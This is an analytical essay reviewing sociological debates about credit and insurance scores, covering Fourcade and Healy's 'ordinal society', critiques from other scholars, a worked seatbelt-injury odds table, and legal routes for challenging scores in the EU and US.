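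Fourcade (2021) argues in *Ordinal citizenship* that any ranking of people also becomes a moral order. People come to think that their scores reveal something intrinsic about them, so a high score feels earned and a low one feels like a personal failure. She cites an experiment by Accominotti and Tadmon (2020), in which presenting a hierarchy through explicit measures strengthened people's belief that those at the top deserved to be there. For example, the bus driver with the good score remembers paying his card bill on time each month and has little reason to think about what would have happened without his parents.

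Fourcade adds that companies often design scores to find profitable customers rather than deserving ones. Credit card companies favour people with long and varied borrowing histories, while a careful person who never borrows may have no score. The economist Friedrich Hayek, whom she quotes, thought it proper for markets to pay people for the value of their services rather than for their merit. On his view, companies may rank customers by profit, but a high rank gives nobody grounds to feel superior.

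Black and white respondents reacted quite differently to their credit scores in a study by Davon Norris, summarised by the Organizations, Occupations and Work (OOW) Section of the American Sociological Association. White respondents saw their scores as important for getting access to resources but as having little meaning beyond that. A substantial gap between the two groups remained after Norris accounted for differences in the scores themselves. He calls credit scores "racialized engines of anxiety".

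People sometimes object to scores even when they predict accurately. In *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), Barbara Kiviat studied the use of credit scores to price car insurance. The scores predict claims, but policymakers resisted them. Many people think an unpaid card bill is an unfair or irrelevant reason to charge a driver more, and find data on actual driving easier to accept. A credit score also can't separate customers' conduct from their circumstances. Several states now try to do so by requiring insurers to consider exceptions for customers whose credit suffered because of illness, divorce or job loss.

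### Ordinal citizenship

Fourcade extends the argument to welfare and social rights with the term "ordinal citizenship", which she defines as "a form of social inclusion that thrives on social measurement, differentiation, and hierarchy". She starts from the British sociologist T. H. Marshall, who argued in 1950 that citizens had gained civil rights, then political rights and finally social rights such as schooling and economic security. Marshall saw that these rights would also divide people. Once every child can go to school, schools sort the children, whose right he described as "the equal right to be recognised as unequal".

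According to Fourcade, people now need credit and internet access to take part fully in society, as they came to need schooling earlier. Companies now offer both to almost everyone, but on terms that depend on each person's data. States have begun to do something similar. Australia gave welfare recipients demerit points for missing required activities and could suspend payments to those who collected too many. From February 2020, American immigration officials could consider credit scores when judging whether green card applicants were likely to need public support. The government abandoned that rule in 2021.

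The American rule is a stronger example than the Australian scheme, because it used a number that lenders had built for their own purposes to help decide who could settle in the country. The Australian scheme counts breaches of known rules and predicts nothing, so it resembles the penalty points on a driving licence more than a credit score.

Fourcade's commentators raised broader doubts. Christian Joppke saw ordinal ranking as a small part of a wider shift towards making people earn their citizenship. Yasemin Soysal pointed out that some people barely notice the rankings applied to them, and Fourcade agreed that the reach of such systems is "still very far from complete". Shamus Khan argued that markets have often given people a place that the state denied them, as the Stonewall Inn did for gay New Yorkers in the 1960s. Fourcade agreed but said this kind of inclusion always had serious drawbacks.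 The Mafia ran the Stonewall and blackmailed some of its customers.

### Old inequality, new inequality

Chorev argues that if the ordinal society is new, it should produce new kinds of inequality, but much of the book shows it reproducing the old ones. She prefers Fourcade and Healy's earlier argument in "Classification Situations" that lenders moved from excluding people to charging them different prices. She thinks the book neglects how discrimination persists despite inclusion.

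On a five-year car loan of $20,000, a borrower at 6 per cent interest pays about $387 a month and a borrower at 16 per cent about $486, a difference of almost $6,000 over the whole loan. The higher payment is also harder to keep up. *Credit Reporting's Vicious Cycles*, a law review article, concludes that wider access to credit may deepen inequalities that began elsewhere, even if credit reports are accurate and scores predict default correctly.

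Fourcade and Healy do not address Chorev's question directly in their symposium reply. They restate the earlier argument, writing that ordinal systems "include as a prelude to stacking", and say that modern statistics produce groupings that cut across the familiar ones. In *Ordinal citizenship*, Fourcade had already written that the new system partly recycles old inequalities and partly creates new ones.

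Scores can put one group at a serious disadvantage even when most of the variation is among people whom the old categories would have treated alike. Suppose that two groups of equal size differ by 80 points in their average score, and that scores within each group have a standard deviation of 100. The 80-point gap is a serious disadvantage for the lower group, but it accounts for only about 14 per cent of the total variance. The book would be stronger if it measured the variation both between and within groups.

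Viljoen asks whether the wrong lies in turning social life into measurements or in the hierarchy that results. She points out that some hierarchies are not unjust, since nobody has a right to be as desired on a dating app as everyone else. Others, such as racial hierarchies, were unjust long before anyone computed them. She thinks the book never settles what is wrong with ranking people, even though it concludes that life in the ordinal society "may well be unbearable".

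Viljoen argues that researchers who find that race predicts default have found evidence of an injustice, but that a lender who uses data with the same pattern to set interest rates "swaps evidence of injustice for instances of injustice". On this view, measurement can be useful or harmful, depending on whether people use it to understand a hierarchy or to hand out its rewards.

Fourcade gave another part of the answer in *The unbearable rightness of being ranked*, three years before the book. Following Accominotti, she argued that scoring makes hierarchy seem natural, and that an institution devoted to measuring differences "has difficulty imagining a community of equals". She therefore objects to the combination of measuring and stratifying, in which measuring does harm by making stratification look necessary. This still doesn't give Viljoen a rule for telling acceptable rankings from unacceptable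 ones.

Brubaker sets aside the debate about bias. He argues that even a perfectly impartial system would change the form of inequality without reducing it. Such a system might even increase inequality, because finer data let an institution match rewards to differences more closely. Suppose an insurer expects two men to cost it $600 and $1,400 a year, and two women $400 and $1,000. If it can price only by sex, it charges each man $1,000 and each woman $700. If it can measure each driver's risk exactly, it charges from $400 to $1,400. Men still pay $300 more than women on average, but the gap between the highest and lowest premiums grows from $300 to $1,000.

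Fourcade and Healy agree that the absence of bias is not enough to justify a score, and they want institutions to show that a method also serves its purpose. They cite the hiring software companies Pymetrics and HireVue, whose outside auditors could check for bias by race and gender but not whether the products worked. This requirement doesn't answer Brubaker's point, because the insurer's exact prices serve their purpose very well.

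In her 2021 reply, Fourcade expresses a "faint hope" that universal policies and public goods, which are based on equal status rather than achievement, will become attractive again. How much inequality a score causes depends on what people lose by scoring badly, and a universal service removes some of those losses however accurate the score is. This works for schooling and health care but does less for mortgages, because lenders still have to decide who is likely to repay.

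## How people can challenge a score

People who think a lender's or insurer's score is unfair can contest it alone or organise with others. In the exchange published by Brubaker and colleagues, Krippner and Hirschman argue that scoring makes organising harder. They contrast class-based pricing, which charges people as members of a group, with attribute-based pricing, which adds up points for their separate traits.

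### Why a number is hard to organise around

The argument assumes that people act together more readily when they share a position and can see that they share it. An insurance class gives them such a position. Krippner and Hirschman reproduce part of a 1979 American car insurance table with 161 cells. One cell, code 8291, held unmarried women of 20 who had taken driver training and drove for pleasure or on a farm. The insurer estimated what such drivers would cost and charged them all the same price. A woman who objected to the price could tell who else was paying it, and some of what she shared with them, such as her sex and age, already mattered outside insurance.

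A credit score groups people who got the same number in different ways. Suppose a lender gives homeowners 40 points and renters 15, and gives 35 points for ten years in a job and 10 for less than one. A renter with ten years in her job and a homeowner who has just started his both get 50, despite sharing neither trait. Real scorecards allow far more combinations. Actuarial Review's *A Traveler's Guide to the Categorization Highway* repeats Krippner and Hirschman's figure of about 750,000 for a fairly simple system that the retailer Montgomery Ward used in the 1960s. Krippner and Hirschman conclude that people with the same score have little reason to recognise one another as a group, so they are less likely to act together.

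### Two campaigns against sex discrimination

Krippner and Hirschman's evidence comes from American feminists' campaigns against both industries. Pennsylvania's supreme court upheld a ban on sex-based car insurance rates in 1984, but the legislature allowed such rates again in 1986 if sound actuarial evidence supported them. In *Bartholomew v. Foster*, Judge Colins (1988) held that the new law violated the state's Equal Rights Amendment.

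The National Organization for Women (NOW) wanted sex removed from the insurers' table, and it also sued over low-mileage drivers, challenging the insurers' practice of charging mostly by the year. If a man drives 15,000 miles a year, a woman drives 9,000 and both pay $600, he pays 4 cents a mile and she pays almost 7. NOW lost in *Pennsylvania National Organization for Women v. Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, Insurance Department* (Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania, 1988), in which State Farm, Nationwide and Allstate had intervened. In *Operation of an Audited-Mile/Year Auto Insurance System Under Pennsylvania Law* (1992), NOW was still arguing for a law that would require insurers to charge by the mile. Krippner and Hirschman think the campaign lasted because sex continued to "show through" the other variables in the table, even after the state had banned sex as a factor.

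The campaign over credit was much shorter. NOW's Credit Task Force wrote to the Federal Reserve in 1979 about the new scoring systems, but it dropped its plans for legal action and disbanded late that year. Krippner and Hirschman write that by then the problem had "slipped from view". According to Actuarial Review, a lender that refused a woman had to give her only four reasons for the refusal. Even the whole formula would have proved little, because a few points on other factors could have changed any one applicant's result.

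A simpler explanation for the end of feminist protest over lending is that the feminists had won, because Congress had banned sex discrimination in lending in 1974. Krippner and Hirschman reply that scoring let discrimination continue by other means, and that feminists knew this at the time. That shows feminists still had something to protest about, but not that scoring ended the protest. Insurance had no federal ban, so campaigners had to fight insurers state by state. Because lending and insurance differed in both the law and the method used to assess people, comparing them can't show how much each difference contributed.

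### The same data as groups and as scores

Fourcade and Healy accept much of this history but deny that the form of the calculation explains it. They note that the legal scholar Jonathan Simon made a similar argument about insurance in 1988, calling actuarial classes "singularly sterile" because they existed only in the actuary's imagination. Krippner and Hirschman showed that he was wrong about insurance, and Fourcade and Healy see no reason to assume that scores are sterile either. They also point out that an insurance table can give people with different traits the same price. In the 1979 table, a married 19-year-old man with driver training paid the same rate as an unmarried 18-year-old woman without it, if both drove to work.

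Their main claim is that group tables and individual scores are two views of the same data, which they call the duality of categories and attributes. They illustrate this with counts of 68,694 people in car accidents, taken from a statistics textbook by Alan Agresti and grouped by sex, location (town or country) and seatbelt use. Among women in towns who wore no seatbelt, 996 were injured and 7,287 were not, so the odds of injury were 996 divided by 7,287, or 0.137. An insurer can treat 0.137 as the rate for a class of drivers, or as one woman's score, which a formula calculates from her sex, location and lack of a seatbelt.

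Readers can test the equivalence on the same counts, using a calculation that is not from Fourcade and Healy. A simple scorecard gives each trait the same effect regardless of a person's other traits. The odds of injury were 0.035 for belted urban men. They were 1.89 times as high for belted urban women, 2.21 times as high for belted rural men and 2.26 times as high for unbelted urban men. Multiplying 0.035 by the ratios for a group's traits predicts the odds for each remaining group.

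| Group | Injured | Uninjured | Actual odds | Odds from separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belted urban men | 380 | 10,969 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Belted urban women | 759 | 11,587 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| Belted rural men | 513 | 6,693 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| Unbelted urban men | 812 | 10,381 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Unbelted rural men | 1,084 | 6,123 | 0.177 | 0.173 |
| Unbelted urban women | 996 | 7,287 | 0.137 | 0.148 |
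| Belted rural women | 757 | 6,134 | 0.123 | 0.145 |
| Unbelted rural women | 973 | 3,246 | 0.300 | 0.327 |

The predictions match the first four rows because the effects come from those rows. The prediction for unbelted rural women is 0.327, about 9 per cent above the actual 0.300, and the prediction for belted rural women is about 17 per cent too high. An insurer could fit the three effects to all eight groups at once, which would spread the error but not remove it.

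The score matches the actual odds exactly only if it includes interactions, which are corrections for particular combinations of traits. It needs one for each pair of traits and one for all three together. These four interactions, the starting value and the three separate effects make eight numbers for eight groups, so the formula contains the same information as the table. Fourcade and Healy's published factors equal the actual odds in every group, so their model must include all four interactions.

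Duality therefore holds for the data but not for every scorecard. With 20 yes-or-no traits, a full table has more than a million cells, while a simple scorecard needs only 21 numbers. It needs so few because it assumes each trait has the same effect on everyone. A rural woman who wears a seat belt would then pay for a risk that the records of drivers like her don't support, and she would have trouble discovering this without the table. FICO's designers partly avoid the problem by first sorting borrowers into groups, such as people with a serious default on file, and giving each group its own scorecard.

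### Krippner and Hirschman's rejoinder

Krippner and Hirschman call the demonstration logically "irrefutable" but think it confuses the mathematics of classes with how people encounter them. Somebody has to turn a class into a set of attributes, and custom, professional norms or regulation may stop them. Krippner and Hirschman trace insurers' attachment to their classes to the mutual societies from which insurance grew. Members of these societies formed a "community of fate" and expected to share losses with people like themselves. A lender's formula has no such tradition, so the lender can change the variables whenever a new set predicts better.

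They concede that their original article overstated how fixed the link between method and politics is. They now say that scoring makes collective action less likely, not impossible, and that insurance may be an unusually strong case. Marketing and political polling also sort people into classes, but they have adopted machine learning much more readily than insurance has.

Krippner and Hirschman agree with Fourcade and Healy that the constant collection of behavioural data discourages protest. But they do not think this collection can be separated from the form of the calculation, because scoring makes it easy to use so many changing variables.

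American flood insurance shows that even a new official category can bring people together. When the Federal Emergency Management Agency redrew its flood maps, it created a new category of person, the flood-zone homeowner. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, many of these homeowners organised under the name "Stop FEMA Now". Anyone could see from the map which neighbours were in the same zone, an advantage that people with a credit score of 610 lack. Subprime borrowers came closest to having this advantage during the foreclosures of the late 2000s, which hit some neighbourhoods very hard. Krippner and Hirschman can hardly imagine better conditions for people with similar scores to organise, so they doubt that they will do so often.

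### Which data count

Fourcade and Healy see disputes over which data are relevant as one way to challenge a score. Their main example is resistance to the use of credit scores in car insurance, which Kiviat studied. In a later survey, Kiviat found that Americans judge such data partly by whether it is logically connected to the outcome. They also ask whether a company's categories group together people who differ morally, such as someone who overspent and someone who fell ill. People can raise these objections without knowing the formula or finding others with the same score.

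Challenges to a score usually change what companies measure, but the scoring continues. A driver who thinks credit records are irrelevant may ask the insurer to use their actual driving instead, which means accepting a tracker in the car. Fourcade and Healy observe that the same driver may welcome the tracker as proof of good driving but resent a speed camera as an intrusion.

People can also challenge the use of stand-ins for protected categories such as race. Facebook used behaviour such as the music people liked to estimate their "ethnic affinity", and let advertisers choose audiences by it. In 2016 ProPublica showed that advertisers could do this even for housing, where American law forbids racial discrimination. Civil rights groups took legal action, and in a 2019 settlement Facebook removed the option from advertisements for housing, jobs and credit.

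In a further settlement, with the Justice Department in 2022, Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed to build a system that compares the people who see a housing advertisement with the wider audience eligible to see it, and reduces differences by sex and estimated race. Meta therefore had to keep estimating who belonged to a group in order to protect that group from its own software.

The Facebook case partly supports both sides of the debate. It supports Fourcade and Healy because a category persisted within a behavioural measure and became the basis of a successful challenge. But the challengers relied on a racial category that organisations and laws already protected, as Krippner and Hirschman would expect. Fourcade and Healy ask what politics might arise around traits without that protection, such as having children or living in a high-crime area, but do not answer the question.

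### What a person can demand

European law gives individuals the strongest rights to an explanation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. Where it allows them, people can usually demand a human review and contest the result. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This closed a gap in which only the lender had a duty to explain the score, even though it didn't have the bureau's formula.

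In February 2025 the same court ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used the data, and that a complex formula alone wouldn't be enough. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be acceptable. If a company claims that its formula is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

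The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 gives people a narrower right than Fourcade and Healy describe. They call the Act the boldest move by any regulator and say it guarantees a right to an explanation and to challenge automated decisions. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them, if they believe the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't entitle them to have the decision changed, which still requires the GDPR. Article 86 covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not car insurance. Fourcade and Healy also cite Article 50, which mainly requires companies to disclose chatbots and artificially generated media and has little to do with scores.

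Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main rules for systems of this kind until December 2027. Article 86 is not among the postponed rules, but the provisions that define a high-risk system are, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before then.

In the United States, a lender must tell a rejected applicant the main reasons for the decision, and the applicant can dispute errors in the credit file. The credit bureau normally has 30 days to investigate. Applicants can use this right to challenge a payment wrongly recorded as missed, but not to argue that a payment missed during an illness shouldn't count, because the right covers the accuracy of the data and not how many points a formula gives for it.

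### What a group can demand

Disparate impact is the American legal doctrine best suited to challenges by groups. It lets people challenge a neutral practice that harms a protected group, unless the lender can show a legitimate business need that no less harmful practice would meet. It suits scoring because challengers compare results and don't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. They also don't have to have received their scores for the same reasons, which removes much of the difficulty that Krippner and Hirschman describe.

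The federal government has largely abandoned disparate-impact claims as a remedy in lending. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule, effective in July 2026, that limits the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to intentional discrimination, including the deliberate use of a stand-in for a protected trait. People can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015.

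Some states also enforce the doctrine. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle claims about its underwriting. The state alleged that one of Earnest's models used the average default rate at each applicant's college, and that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Such a model judges applicants partly by the record of a group, which fits Fourcade and Healy's point that a category can be part of a score.

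In Europe, approved consumer organisations can sue on behalf of many people whose data rights a company has violated. EU law also bans indirect discrimination by race or sex in access to goods and services, a rule similar to the American doctrine. In 2011 a Belgian consumer group, Test-Achats, won a case that ended sex-based insurance pricing across the EU from December 2012. Insurers had used sex openly as a category, and nobody has won a comparable case against a credit score.

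### The doubt about a unified challenge

All these challenges concern a single practice or industry. Fourcade and Healy write in the book that the spread of ranking into every part of life makes "a unified challenge difficult to envision", though they do not deny that narrower challenges can succeed. Several reviewers asked for more on remedies and resistance, and in *Tales of light and darkness* (2026) Fourcade and Healy gave two reasons for their doubt. The first is that people often find these systems irresistible to use. Authorities in Buenos Aires, for example, struggled to outlaw Uber because so many passengers and drivers wanted it. The second is that the systems are decentralised and steer behaviour directly, without having to persuade anyone, so they are hard to identify as a source of oppression.

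These reasons fit apps better than credit scores, because few people enjoy being scored by a lender, and anyone refused credit can see from the letter which company sent it. For credit, a better explanation seems to be Krippner and Hirschman's point that people have difficulty finding others in the same position. Fourcade and Healy come close to this when they add that people under pressure to improve their own position find solidarity harder to imagine.

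Chorev (2025), in *The digitalizing process*, questions whether solidarity has declined as much as the book suggests. She points to Black Lives Matter, which began with the experiences of African Americans but welcomed others, and to the Palestinian solidarity movement, in which many Jewish activists took part. Both are good evidence that people still form broad movements in a digital society. But neither formed around a score, so they do not show that people with bad scores can organise on that basis.

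Barnard and Fourcade describe a broader resistance to ranking. Some people appeal to kinds instead of rank, either by insisting on the importance of groups such as races or by refusing to let anyone compare things they regard as unique. Populists appeal to numbers, treating the size of a majority as the only test of legitimacy. Barnard and Fourcade call this a "cardinal revolt".

People can also use a scale to challenge a category. In the 1950s, American officials usually sent children they classed as mentally retarded to institutions. Some parents used intelligence scales to argue that there was a range between these children and "normal" ones. This range came to be called learning disability, and the parents used the argument to get their children into ordinary schools with extra help.
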